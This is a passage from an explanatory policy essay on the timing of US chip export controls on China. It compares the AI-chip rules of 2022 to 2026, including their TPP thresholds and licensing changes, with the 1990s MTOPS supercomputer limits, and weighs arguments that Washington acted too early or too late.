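# The timing of chip export controls on China

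## How the controls work and what it means to time them well

Export controls require sellers to get government permission before shipping certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Since 2019 the United States has used them to limit which advanced computer chips, chipmaking machines and machine parts China can buy. The stated purpose is to slow China's military modernisation and, since 2022, its development of artificial intelligence (AI), which runs on large numbers of advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules.

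People disagree about the timing of these controls. Some critics think Washington acted years late and left gaps open while Chinese firms bought in bulk. Others think it cut off products that China would soon make for itself, and so gave up a large market for little benefit. Both complaints depend on how long it takes to write a rule, use up a stockpile, or build a rival industry. Those times differ a lot from one product to another, so it helps to start with how an AI chip is made.

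### Making an AI chip

To make an AI chip, engineers at a company such as Nvidia or AMD, both American, first design it by laying out billions of transistors with specialised software, mostly from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA. Nvidia then sends the design to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. For the most advanced chips, the foundry is usually Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

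The foundry builds the circuit on a disc of silicon, layer by layer. A lithography machine projects the pattern of each layer with light, and other machines deposit material, etch it away and inspect the result. Older lithography machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, while the newest use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a shorter wavelength and can print finer lines. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines, and they cost over $100 million each, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). Most of the other advanced machines come from American firms (Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA) and from Tokyo Electron in Japan.

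A fast processor is of little use if it has to wait for data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) solves this by stacking memory chips and placing them right next to the processor. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the controls from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts HBM's speed at 3.35 terabytes a second, compared with 25 gigabytes a second for traditional memory. Three companies supplied all HBM in 2023: South Korea's SK Hynix (53%) and Samsung (38%), and the American firm Micron (9%). The last step, packaging, joins processor and memory into one unit.

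The United States is strong in chip design and equipment but weak in manufacturing. It has 51% of world chip design, 68% of design software and licensed designs, and 47% of chipmaking equipment, but only 10% of fabrication and 3% of assembly, testing and packaging, according to industry figures in Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated exposing bottlenecks* (2025). East Asia leads in the manufacturing steps. So the US government can stop an American company from selling a finished chip, but the factory that made the chip is probably in Taiwan, and the memory inside it is probably Korean.

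Controls can target finished chips, the machines that make them, or their components. Limits on finished chips directly keep computing power out of Chinese data centres, while limits on machines make it harder for China to produce its own chips. Limits on components, of which high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the most important, can hold back even a Chinese firm that can design and manufacture a decent processor, because the processor still needs memory to work with.

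### The parts of a control

A US export control usually combines a technical limit, a licensing policy, a list of firms and a claim of jurisdiction over goods made abroad. BIS can change any one of these without changing the others.

The technical limit decides which products need a licence. For AI chips the main measure is total processing performance (TPP): trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation, meaning the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. Nvidia's A100, a 2020 model, shows how it works. NVIDIA's *A100 datasheet* gives 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so

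TPP = 312 × 16 = 4,992.

The limit in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) was 4,800, so the A100 was over it by 4%. Multiplying by bit length stops a seller from choosing a flattering format. The same chip does 624 trillion operations on 8-bit numbers, and 624 × 8 is again 4,992. (Where the formats give different results, the highest one counts.)

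The 2022 limit applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, which was exactly the A100's speed. Nvidia soon sold China chips with slower links. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link condition, gave TPP its present name, and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's computing silicon in square millimetres. Under the 2023 rule, a data-centre chip needs a licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 reaches that density if its computing area is about 270 square millimetres or less. Without the density test, a buyer could build a powerful system from many small, efficient chips that each had a TPP below 4,800. A lower tier covers weaker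 data-centre chips, which can qualify for an exception from the licence requirement.

The licensing policy sets how BIS judges an application. For most of the items in the 2022 rule, BIS adopted a presumption of denial, meaning it refuses unless there is a special reason to approve. BIS can change this policy without changing the rest of the control. In January 2026 it moved Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, as described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). The chips still needed a licence, but sellers now had a real chance of getting one.

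The Entity List names foreign organisations to which sellers may not ship controlled goods without a licence. Because the list applies to named organisations, a firm can sometimes escape the restrictions by reorganising. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a Congressional Research Service report for the US Congress, gives the example of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, which sold its Honor phone business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020. BIS did not list Honor, which went back to licensing American technology. Sellers can also get licences to supply firms that are on the list. Between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS reportedly licensed over $100 billion of exports to two listed firms, Huawei and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading chipmaker.

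The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to certain goods made abroad. Suppose a Taiwanese foundry uses American machines and software to make a chip for a Chinese customer. No American company is selling anything, but BIS treats certain products of American technology as subject to US law wherever they are made. If the rule covers the chip, the foundry needs an American licence to ship it. BIS extended the rule in May 2020 to chips that foreign firms made for Huawei, in 2022 to advanced computing chips and supercomputers, and in December 2024 to chipmaking machines and HBM, which brought in the Korean memory makers. The rule is powerful because American firms supply a large share of chipmaking equipment and design software, and few advanced factories could do without either.

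Even so, the US government has preferred to have allied governments impose matching rules. An ally imposed the first important restriction of the current period when the Netherlands, under American pressure, blocked the sale of an EUV machine that SMIC would otherwise have received in 2019.

### The main rules, 2019 to 2026

The Congressional Research Service has compiled a chronology of the American rules up to September 2025, and Caixin's *Export Restriction Timeline* (2025) includes the August 2022 limit on design software. Two law firms describe the large changes of 2026. Pillsbury covers the January rule, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) covers the November rule.

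| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The Netherlands, under US pressure, blocks the first EUV machine for China |
| May 2019 | BIS puts Huawei on the Entity List |
| June 2019 | BIS lists five Chinese supercomputing organisations |
| May 2020 | BIS extends the foreign direct product rule to chips made for Huawei |
| December 2020 | BIS puts SMIC on the Entity List |
| August 2022 | BIS limits design software for the next generation of transistors |
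| October 2022 | BIS sets the first limit on AI chips and restricts chipmaking machines |
| March 2023 | The Netherlands agrees to restrict its most advanced DUV machines |
| October 2023 | BIS drops the link-speed condition and adds performance density |
| December 2024 | BIS restricts HBM and more machines, and lists 140 more organisations |
| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips |
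| April 2025 | BIS requires a licence for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for China |
| May 2025 | BIS abandons the AI Diffusion Rule; it also restricts design software, until July |
| August 2025 | BIS approves H20 sales in return for 15% of the proceeds |
| September 2025 | BIS withdraws standing permissions for Samsung and SK Hynix plants in China |
| January 2026 | BIS opens H200 sales to case-by-case review |
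| November 2026 | BIS requires licences for chips in data centres that rent large computing power to Chinese firms |

The three big rounds of controls in 2022, 2023 and 2024 came twelve and then about fourteen months apart. In 2025 the rules changed every month or two, with some changes tightening the controls and others loosening them. The November 2026 rule also uses total processing performance (TPP), but adds it up across a whole data centre or a group of linked data centres. Its threshold is a TPP of 12,000,000, equivalent to about 2,400 A100 chips.

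### Three delays

The first delay is the time between a need becoming visible and a rule taking effect. BIS can act quickly. It issued the October 2022 rule without the usual advance comment period, citing urgency. The limits on machines applied at once and those on chips two weeks later. But reaching agreement within the government and with allies takes longer than drafting a rule, and trade diplomacy can add further delay. BIS reportedly held back new controls during the 2025 tariff talks with China.

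A slow rule also gives Chinese firms time to see a control coming and stockpile before it applies. Grace periods have a similar effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) published its HBM limits on 5 December and required compliance from 31 December. China can also use antitrust law to help its firms stockpile. As a condition of approving an Nvidia takeover in 2020, its antitrust regulator required the company to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors.

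The second delay runs from the rule to an actual shortage. For finished chips it is fairly short. A data centre takes months to buy and install chips, and an AI company takes months more to train a model on them, so a limit might affect Chinese AI after a year or two if there is no big stockpile. The delay is longer for chipmaking machines, because a factory keeps using the ones it has and is held back only when it tries to expand or make finer circuits. According to AI Frontiers, by July 2025 the limits on machines had greatly slowed Chinese chipmaking, while the limits on chips had not stopped Chinese companies from training competitive models. However, the machine limits began three years earlier, and the finding rests on a guess about what SMIC would have built with EUV machines.

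The third delay runs from shortage to substitution, when Chinese products replace the restricted ones. A control has its effect during this period. If a shortage begins two years after a rule and Chinese suppliers fill it three years later, the rule has been effective for three years, however long it stays on the books. A control may itself shorten this delay, because it gives Chinese suppliers customers who can't buy elsewhere. BIS acknowledged in 2023 that its restrictions might give Chinese firms such an opening. But China set itself the goal of a world-leading chip industry by 2030 in 2014, well before the current controls, so some of the substitution would have happened anyway. How much is probably the hardest thing to estimate in the debate.

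The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* says the controls' effectiveness depends on whether transformative AI arrives within two to three years or takes a decade or more. In the first case, a quick limit on chips could matter enormously, while a new limit on chipmaking machines might come too late to matter. In the second, China has time to build its own chip supply, so denying it the machines looks like the better choice.

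### Too loose and too strict

A control goes stale when its limit no longer separates what it was meant to separate. This can happen in two opposite ways.

A control becomes too loose when it misses products that now matter, sometimes through neglect. American exports of chipmaking machines to China more than doubled between 2014 and 2019, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, attributes this especially to fewer of the machines being under control. A control can also become too loose when buyers find a new way to use the same product. The November 2026 rule responds to the growth of remote access, which lets a Chinese company use chips it could not import by renting them in a third country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop firms from getting around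 the existing limits on shipments.

A control becomes too strict when it blocks what China already makes or can buy elsewhere, because the seller loses revenue while the buyer loses very little. BIS has in effect accepted this test. It said its 2022 list was aimed at "key gateway items" that Chinese firms needed and that China did not make, and it said in 2023 that its technical limits "over time may need to be reevaluated". An item is no longer a gateway once a Chinese factory makes an equal product in volume. A few laboratory samples would not be enough, since China could make a thousand good chips and still need a million.

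The two faults can occur at the same time. For instance, a limit on processors may have become pointless while the memory they need is still unrestricted. The faults call for opposite remedies, so mistaking one for the other does harm.

Whether a limit is stale also depends on its aim. Until 2022 American policy followed a sliding scale, which tried to keep China a couple of generations behind. A fixed limit becomes too strict under that policy as technology improves, so officials have to raise it. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, rejected the sliding scale in favour of "as large a lead as possible". Under that aim, a fixed limit's age is no reason to raise it, because the limit holds China further behind the best chips each year as they improve.

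### Four questions for each control

The same four questions can be put to a supercomputer limit from the 1990s and to a rule on rented chips from 2026:

1. When did the need for the control, or the gap in an existing one, become visible?
2. When did a rule take effect?
3. What did China buy or build in between?
4. How long did the new limit hold?

The first date is the easiest to get wrong, because a gap that looks obvious now may have been one worry among dozens at the time. A fair date must rest on something officials could have known then: a product on sale, a published warning, or a shipment in the customs figures. The fourth is the date a limit stops holding. This happens when sellers offer a legal product that does much the same job, Chinese firms get the restricted product in quantity by another route, China makes its own in volume, or Washington gives up the limit.

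## Supercomputer export limits in the 1990s and 2000s

From 1991 to 2006, American officials decided which computers needed an export licence mainly by their speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Officials calculated this from the hardware alone, chiefly from how fast the processors ran each type of instruction and how many bits they handled at a time. The limit on AI chips is calculated in much the same way. Ordinary processors improved so fast in those years that the government raised the MTOPS limit almost a thousandfold, and critics thought it acted too slowly at some points and too soon at others.

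### The Cold War record

Through the mid-1980s the United States controlled nearly every computer bound for a communist country and coordinated with its allies through a committee called CoCom. It lifted its controls on the first personal computers in January 1985, because factories around the world were making millions of them. Supercomputers stayed under control, and from 1984 the United States and Japan jointly regulated their sale.

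Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) judged the Cold War policy "effective beyond reasonable expectations" in *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense departments. They knew of few cases in which a hostile country had secretly obtained a Western supercomputer and used it. The most powerful computer the Soviets produced in series, the Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s, performed 94 million calculations a second, while the American Cray-1 of 1976 peaked at 160 million.

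The critique *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse*, by contrast, argues that much of the effort failed. It also argues that the controls weakened the industry American security depended on, because they fell hardest on the newest products, where American firms had their biggest lead. It cites a 1987 National Academy of Sciences estimate that the system cost exporters $9.3 billion a year.

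The Soviet lag doesn't show how much the controls contributed, since the Soviet chip industry was weak anyway. India's experience suggests that controls could also backfire. Its weather bureau got a Cray supercomputer in 1986, on conditions that kept other scientists from using it. Indian engineers, annoyed by the restrictions and the price, built their own machine from 64 Western processors that anyone could buy. By 1992 its peak speed was 1.5 billion calculations a second.

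### A thousandfold rise

China belonged to the third of four country groups, along with India, Pakistan and Russia. For several years, military buyers in this group faced a lower limit than civilian ones. The limits up to 1994 come from Goodman and colleagues. Those for 1995 and 1999 come from *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999), by the Bureau of Export Administration (later BIS). The later limits come from two White House documents, *Export Controls on Computers* (2000) and *Changes to U.S. Dual-Use Export Controls* (2002).

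| Decision | Limit (MTOPS) | Months to the next decision |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | 32 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 20 |
| October 1995 | 2,000 military, 7,000 civilian | 45 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 military, 12,300 civilian | 7 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 military, 20,000 civilian | 6 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 5 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 12 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 49 |

The first two limits determined which machines counted as supercomputers and needed special safeguards. From 1995, the limits determined which machines needed a licence for sale to China.

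Between June 1991 and January 2002 the limit rose 974-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Processors improved at a similar rate. In August 2000 the White House reported that the standard PC processor had become sixteen times faster since the 1995 decision took effect, a doubling about every 14 months. Six months earlier it had put the factor at eight, so these figures are rough. Over the same period the civilian limit only quadrupled, but between July 1999 and January 2002 it doubled every seven and a half months.

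Chinese buyers could get most of what they wanted legally. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported in *Computer Export Controls* that the United States approved the export of 4,092 high-performance computers to China, Russia and other sensitive countries between November 1997 and August 1999. China accounted for 1,924 of these, more than any other country. Only 141 of the 4,092 needed a licence.

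### When a limit can work

Goodman and colleagues wanted officials to base the limit on evidence instead of negotiating it with industry. They started from three premises: some military problems need very powerful computers, some hostile countries could use them, and governments can control their sale. The first and third premises set the range in which a limit makes sense.

Let U be the performance of the strongest computer that governments cannot practically control, and let A be the lowest performance that will do for a sensitive use. A limit L is workable only if

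U ≤ L < A.

If L is below U, buyers get round it easily and honest sellers lose business. If L is at or above A, a buyer can legally get a machine that does the sensitive job. When U passes A, no limit can protect that use. (If the target country has a better machine of its own, its performance takes the place of U.)

To find U, the study looked at a computer's size, price and age, the number already sold, whether dealers or the maker sold it, and how easily an owner could upgrade it. By nearly all of these measures, Silicon Graphics' Challenge servers were hard to control. Customers had bought several thousand of them, many through dealers. A buyer could get a small version, under the limit, for a few hundred thousand dollars or less and then add processor boards without telling anyone. The study assumed that a machine of this kind becomes uncontrollable about two years after its launch.

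This put U at about 4,200 MTOPS in 1995, 4,800 in 1996 and 7,600 in 1997. To find A, the researchers asked American military and weapons specialists for the least powerful computer that would do each job. One group of uses, including radar image processing and acoustic sensor development, began at around 7,000 MTOPS. A second group, including military weather forecasting, began at around 10,000.

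In 1995, then, any limit from 4,200 to just under 7,000 could protect both groups. By 1997 U would be above 7,000 and no limit could protect the first group, though one between 7,600 and 10,000 could still protect the second. The study projected that U would pass 16,000 before the end of the decade, after which controls could no longer protect many of the uses in the second group either. Basic nuclear weapons design and codebreaking, the traditional reasons for the controls, were already below U in 1995.

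These numbers are less reliable than they look. The researchers had only about three months. They measured what Americans used, but scientists with poorer hardware sometimes write more efficient programs, so the true A may have been lower. In *Export Controls* (1998), GAO told Congress that the study was a key element in the government's decision and that its evidence had two significant limitations. The study's forecast of U was fairly accurate, however. In February 2000 the White House put the level of widely available computers at 12,500 MTOPS, a little below what the study had predicted.

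By this test, the limits of October 1995 had problems from the start. The military limit of 2,000 was less than half of U, so it could do little more than prompt a closer look at sales that went through official channels. Goodman and colleagues warned in November 1995 that the civilian limit of 7,000 would fail in 1997, and asked for a review at least once a year. The next decision came in July 1999, about two years after the predicted failure. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed supercomputer limits obsolete and proposed indexing them.

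### Congress imposes a wait

Congress made the limits even slower to revise. A defence act of November 1997 required sellers to notify the Commerce Department before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to China's group of countries. Officials then had ten days to demand a licence application. The president could raise this notification level only after giving Congress 180 days' notice. The Bureau of Export Administration (1999) tied the change in the military limit to the date the new notification level took effect, so it was delayed too.

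In July 1999, the White House decided to raise the notification level for computer exports to 6,500 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), and the change took effect on 23 January 2000. Nine days later, the White House announced a level of 12,500, which took effect on 14 August. It had already announced the next level, 28,000, on 3 August. During 2000, Congress cut the wait before a new level could take effect to 60 days, so the 28,000 level was in force for only 22 days, from 26 February to 20 March 2001, before a level of 85,000 replaced it.

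The 180-day wait also set the pace of the reviews. The White House's *Telephone Briefing by Chief of Staff John Podesta* (2001) explains that the administration reviewed the limits about every six months because the statute ran on that cycle. Some delay was defensible because the government can't recall a computer once it has shipped, but 180 days was a long time when processors doubled in speed in little more than a year.

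### Foreign availability and the auditors

The 1997 act also required the president to justify each increase in a report to Congress. The report had to cover how far foreign countries could supply computers between the old and new levels, every potential military use of such computers, and the effect of those uses on American security. GAO reviewed the reports and repeatedly found them inadequate.

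The export regulations include a formal test of foreign supply, called a foreign availability assessment. Officials determine whether buyers can get items of comparable quality from non-American sources in quantities large enough to make the American control ineffective. The Commerce Department could have run this test before the limit rose to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002, but it didn't. Its officials told GAO that industry had made its case informally and that the department lacked the resources for such assessments.

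Industry's case turned out to be wrong. The president's report named ten companies that would be selling servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors by early 2002. GAO contacted all ten for *Export Controls* (2002) and found that only one, Unisys, was making such servers. Some of the others had no plans to, because they saw no software or market for such powerful machines. Japan, the other leading exporter, sold no computers of this class to China, Russia or India in 2001. Machines at or below the new limit met 98% of the US Defense Department's military computing needs.

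GAO had found a similar problem with the July 1999 increase. According to its *Export Controls* (1999), the president's report implied more foreign supply than the government's own study supported, and American companies and their partners dominated the market for most high-performance computers.

GAO was right about foreign supply, but the administration had a better argument, which was that a product with no foreign rival can still be impossible to control if thousands of dealers sell the American version. The Challenge servers of 1995 were an example. The 1997 act focused on foreign suppliers, while officials mostly set the limit by what they thought they could enforce. Even by that standard, the 190,000 limit looks premature. Hardly anyone was selling machines that powerful, so officials could still have kept track of the few that existed.

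### Clusters

A cluster is a group of ordinary computers networked to work on one problem. Clusters were hard to control under the MTOPS limits for two reasons. First, by the late 1990s their parts were office computers, standard network cables and free software, none of which governments could control. Second, the MTOPS formula applied to single machines and included no method for rating a network of them.

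By January 2001 the Clinton administration had concluded that hardware controls were becoming useless. It set the export limit at 85,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) because, according to the Defense Department, relatively unskilled people could easily network uncontrolled computers to reach that level. William Reinsch, a Commerce under secretary, told reporters that this equalled 32 Pentium III processors. Each would therefore account for roughly 2,700 MTOPS, below the separate limit of 6,500 for individual processors. In *Export Controls on High Performance Computers* (2001), the White House asked Congress to repeal the requirement to use MTOPS and proposed guarding specialised military software instead.

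But a cluster isn't always a good substitute for a supercomputer with the same total performance. Clusters work well for tasks like image analysis, where each computer can work alone for a long time, but poorly when the computers must keep exchanging results, because the network is much slower than the connections inside a supercomputer. In a weather-forecasting test described by Goodman and colleagues, a cluster ran four times slower than a single Cray processor and gained little from having more than eight machines. They estimated that clusters or networks of computers whose export couldn't be effectively controlled would be enough for about two-thirds of the weapons research and testing programs they examined.

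American officials never agreed on how much clustering weakened the export limits. A Defense Department analysis in October 2001 found that clusters did not match stand-alone supercomputers, but in 2002 the State Department told the GAO that clustering had made effective control impossible.

The government finally replaced MTOPS in 2006, after the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of countries that succeeded CoCom, agreed on a new formula in December 2005. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) adopted Adjusted Peak Performance, which measures trillions of calculations a second, weighted by type of processor. Vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once, get more weight. The extra weight made sense because clusters were poor substitutes for vector machines in work such as weather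 forecasting.

The new limit was 0.75 weighted trillion calculations a second. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reports that officials could not show how they had picked that figure over the alternatives. Since the 2002 increase, Commerce had licensed 29 computers for export under extensive conditions. Under the new limit, 28 of them would have needed no licence.

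### How far the comparison with AI chips goes

AI chips share some features that made the 1990s computers hard to control. They are small and easy to resell, and buyers can combine many weaker ones, which is why BIS added a density test in 2023. The computer makers that Goodman and colleagues consulted thought they would lose track of a model after selling between 200 and several thousand units, and Nvidia sells far more chips than that.

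Supply is very different today. The 2001 report listed ten makers of large servers in four countries, even if it was wrong about their plans, and the servers used mass-market processors. A handful of companies design advanced AI chips, and TSMC makes most of the chips. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that AMD and Intel were narrowing Nvidia's lead, but not by enough to change the market much. Office computers are also no longer a useful substitute for the controlled hardware.

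The systems are also much larger. A buyer could match the 2001 limit with 32 processors, whereas the November 2026 limit on rented computing power corresponds to about 2,400 A100s. A smuggler might get 32 chips across a border in a suitcase, but getting thousands, along with the fast links and electricity to run them, takes a much bigger operation that investigators are more likely to notice.

Another difference is that the demand for computing, A, keeps rising at the frontier of AI. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that the computing demand of large AI models doubles every 6 to 10 months, while the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's best chips doubles only every 17 months. In the 1990s, A stayed level or fell for any given military problem as programmers found more efficient methods, so U was bound to overtake it. A limit could therefore keep a rival from the frontier of AI for longer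 than the MTOPS limits protected any one weapons program. It would do much less to stop a rival from matching last year's model, because the computing needed to match it falls over time, as it did for radar processing.

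## The decision to act in October 2022

Until the autumn of 2022, most Chinese firms could buy Nvidia's best AI chips without a licence. The United States restricted whole supercomputers above a performance limit, which had risen to 29 weighted teraflops (trillion calculations a second), but not the chips inside them or most of the machines that make such chips. On 7 October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted both the chips and the machines.

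Most commentary dealt with how sweeping the new rule was. In *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, Rasser and Wolf (2022) asked why it came when it did and concluded that the Biden administration had the timing right. Martijn Rasser worked at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Kevin Wolf ran export administration at the Commerce Department from 2010 to 2017.

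The October 2022 rule covered more than chips and machines. BIS barred American citizens, residents and companies from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. It cut off American parts for Chinese firms that build chipmaking machines. It also extended US law to foreign-made goods bound for Chinese supercomputers, or for 28 companies that had supported the Chinese military's computing. The ban on American help had an immediate effect because factories can't stockpile engineers in advance, as they can machines and spare parts. ASML and Naura, a Beijing machine maker, soon pulled American staff off the affected work.

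### From a fixed lead to the largest possible one

On 16 September, three weeks before the rule, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan explained the thinking behind it. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022), he called for replacing the sliding scale with the largest possible lead in advanced processors and memory. Wolf called the speech "a transformational document" in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*. CSIS's *Schrödinger's Cat Emerges from the Bag*, a column from the time, described it as the most explicit statement so far of a shift that the columnist had predicted several weeks earlier.

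When to act depends on which of the two aims officials pursue. Under a sliding scale, they hold back a chip until American firms sell one two generations better. China could have bought the A100 once the successor to Nvidia's H100 was on sale. Imposing the control a year late would have done limited harm, because officials were going to release the chip anyway.

If the aim is the largest possible lead, every month of open sales reduces that lead, and there is no release date to wait for. Washington should then act as soon as it can make a control work. Waiting makes sense only if the control would be much stronger later, either because China will need the product more or because allies will have joined in. Much of the argument over October 2022 is about whether either was true.

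Sullivan also drew a lesson from the restrictions imposed on Russia in early 2022. He said that they had forced Russia to put chips from dishwashers in military equipment, and that controls could wear down an adversary's forces over time if they were robust, durable and comprehensive. Russia's case is a poor guide to China, which has the money, engineers and home market to build substitutes. The restrictions on Russia also had allied backing from the start, which the October rule lacked.

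### Four premises and how they have aged

Rasser and Wolf's best-supported premise is that China depended on foreign chipmaking equipment. It had no domestic source for the machines that advanced chips require, and Dutch, Japanese and American companies supplied 90% of the world market. The dependence was still plain three years later. AI Frontiers cites testimony by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. In 2024, China had legally imported about a million downgraded Nvidia chips.

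They also argued that a much better chip was about to ship. The A100 had been the most advanced AI chip on the market until Nvidia released the H100 that October, so BIS's rule covered the new chip from its launch. Dario Amodei, CEO of the American AI company Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025 that any H100s in China must have been smuggled. A year's delay would have let Chinese firms stockpile them openly. But the gain was smaller than it first looked, because about a month after the rule Nvidia announced the A800, which had nearly the A100's computing power but a slower link to other chips. Rasser and Wolf said that officials might have to change the limit if such chips could still train leading models.

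Rasser and Wolf also disagreed with people who wanted Washington to save its leverage for later, because they thought nobody could forecast that leverage. China was hiding its progress, and joint research with Americans was dwindling. Computing was so expensive that AI researchers had good reason to look for methods that needed less of it. A Chinese company could also always use computers abroad.

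The guess about cheaper methods was half right. Amodei estimated that by 2025 the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year. But companies spent the savings on better models, so the largest ones needed more chips than before. Extending the 2022 trend in demand would have given a good forecast.

They correctly pointed out in December 2022 that American and allied rules let companies sell China computing services run on computers abroad, unless the seller knew that the work was for weapons of mass destruction. BIS did not act on that gap until November 2026.

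If nobody knows whether leverage will rise or fall, waiting might help or hurt, so uncertainty alone isn't a reason to act early. A better argument for acting early, which also applied to supercomputers in the 1990s, is that Washington can lift a control but can't recall hardware once it has shipped. Critics fairly reply that Washington can't undo the growth of a Chinese chip industry either.

Finally, Rasser and Wolf argued that China could not become self-sufficient in chips just by spending money. They said that China had fallen well short of the targets it set in 2015, that corruption had held its industry back, and that the country lacked components, skills and know-how as well as machines. Their argument looks weaker now than it did in 2022. According to *Where Are They Now*, a newsletter from Eye on China, China met less than 10% of its own demand for AI chips in 2020 and 41% in 2025.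 Part of that rise would have happened even if Chinese output had not grown, because the controls reduced what Nvidia could sell there.

The premise also overlooked how willing Beijing would be to go without better foreign chips. In April 2026 Lutnick said that Nvidia had sold no H200s in China because the Chinese government wouldn't let companies buy them. Blocking better foreign chips guarantees domestic chipmakers a market, which may help them more than a subsidy would.

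### The case that Washington acted too early

In 2022 the computing needed to train a leading AI model was doubling about every 10 months. Over two years that comes to

2^(24/10) ≈ 5.3.

A Chinese lab that lost its chip supply in October 2024 would therefore have had to find about five times as much computing power to match the frontier as one that lost it in October 2022. On this view, a cut-off does the most damage when the buyer is unprepared and most needs the chips. Washington instead acted while the largest models were still fairly small, which gave China years to prepare for larger ones.

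CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* also sets out why critics thought China would have stayed unprepared without the controls. They made this argument in the weeks after 1 September 2022, when the first restrictions on Nvidia's and AMD's best chips became public. They argued that Chinese designers of AI chips couldn't win customers at home because Nvidia's and AMD's chips were better, and couldn't improve their own chips because they had too few customers to reach an efficient scale. American sales kept the Chinese designers in that position and earned American firms a profit. In the critics' view, the controls sent that revenue to the Chinese designers and gave them a chance to reach that scale.

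Later critics raised two more problems. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* warns that China has redoubled its subsidised research, which could produce a technology that leapfrogs the current one. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that Chinese engineers have learned to use chips more efficiently because they are scarce. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, looking back after three years, acknowledges that the controls gained time but argues that they also pushed China towards self-reliance.

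Amodei rejects the argument, prompted by the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap and capable models, that a shortage of chips made the company more efficient. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 of Nvidia's H100s and related chips, which he guessed was within a factor of two or three of what the major American AI companies had. If so, DeepSeek wasn't short enough of chips for scarcity to explain much of its ingenuity. Amodei competes with DeepSeek and could not confirm the 50,000 figure, which comes from a press report, but it still weakens the argument.

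The bigger weakness of the argument that the controls came too early is its account of what would have happened if Washington had waited. Beijing's plans for its own chip industry were years old, and Washington had cut off Huawei in 2020, so Chinese leaders already had reason to consider American supply unreliable before October 2022. Chinese factories would also have bought more chipmaking machines during two more years of open sales. And American officials would have had to keep the planned cut-off quiet for two years, then carry it out just before a presidential election.

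Still, the argument about customers is a good one. The controls gave Chinese internet companies a commercial reason to accept worse chips, regardless of Beijing's plans. They had little commercial reason to do so before.

### The case that Washington acted too late

Tarun Chhabra, who had served on the Biden administration's National Security Council, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the administration's action had not been "decisive or rapid enough" to protect the American lead in AI (Chhabra, 2025). This was partly self-criticism, but by then he worked for Anthropic, which gains if its Chinese rivals are short of chips.

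The dates give the complaint some support. According to AI Frontiers, American officials began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to keep its EUV machines from SMIC, so they already saw chipmaking machines as a security matter. Yet they let most of the machines just below EUV stay on open sale for another four years, when SMIC and others could use them to make fairly advanced chips. Rasser and Wolf report that ASML's sales in China doubled between 2019 and 2021. Every machine sold in those years can keep making chips under any later control, as long as its owner can maintain it.

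The Biden administration was also responsible for part of the delay. It issued the rule 21 months after taking office, although Rasser and Wolf write that White House officials had been discussing limits on chipmaking machines with the Dutch and Japanese governments since Biden's inauguration in January 2021.

The charge of delay is weaker for AI chips. AI Frontiers attributes the October 2022 decision partly to officials' growing awareness of scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as companies train them with more computing power. Before Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020, few people outside the field had reason to think that graphics processors should be controlled like weapons components. Chip controls would have been a guess in 2019 but reasonable by 2021, so a fair estimate of the delay is about one year for chips and about four for chipmaking machines.

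Someone could hold both complaints at once, because chipmaking machines help China build a rival industry, while sales of finished chips take customers away from that industry. If the main worry is Chinese self-sufficiency, the best policy might have been to restrict machines in 2018 and allow chip sales for longer than BIS did.

### The case for waiting for the allies

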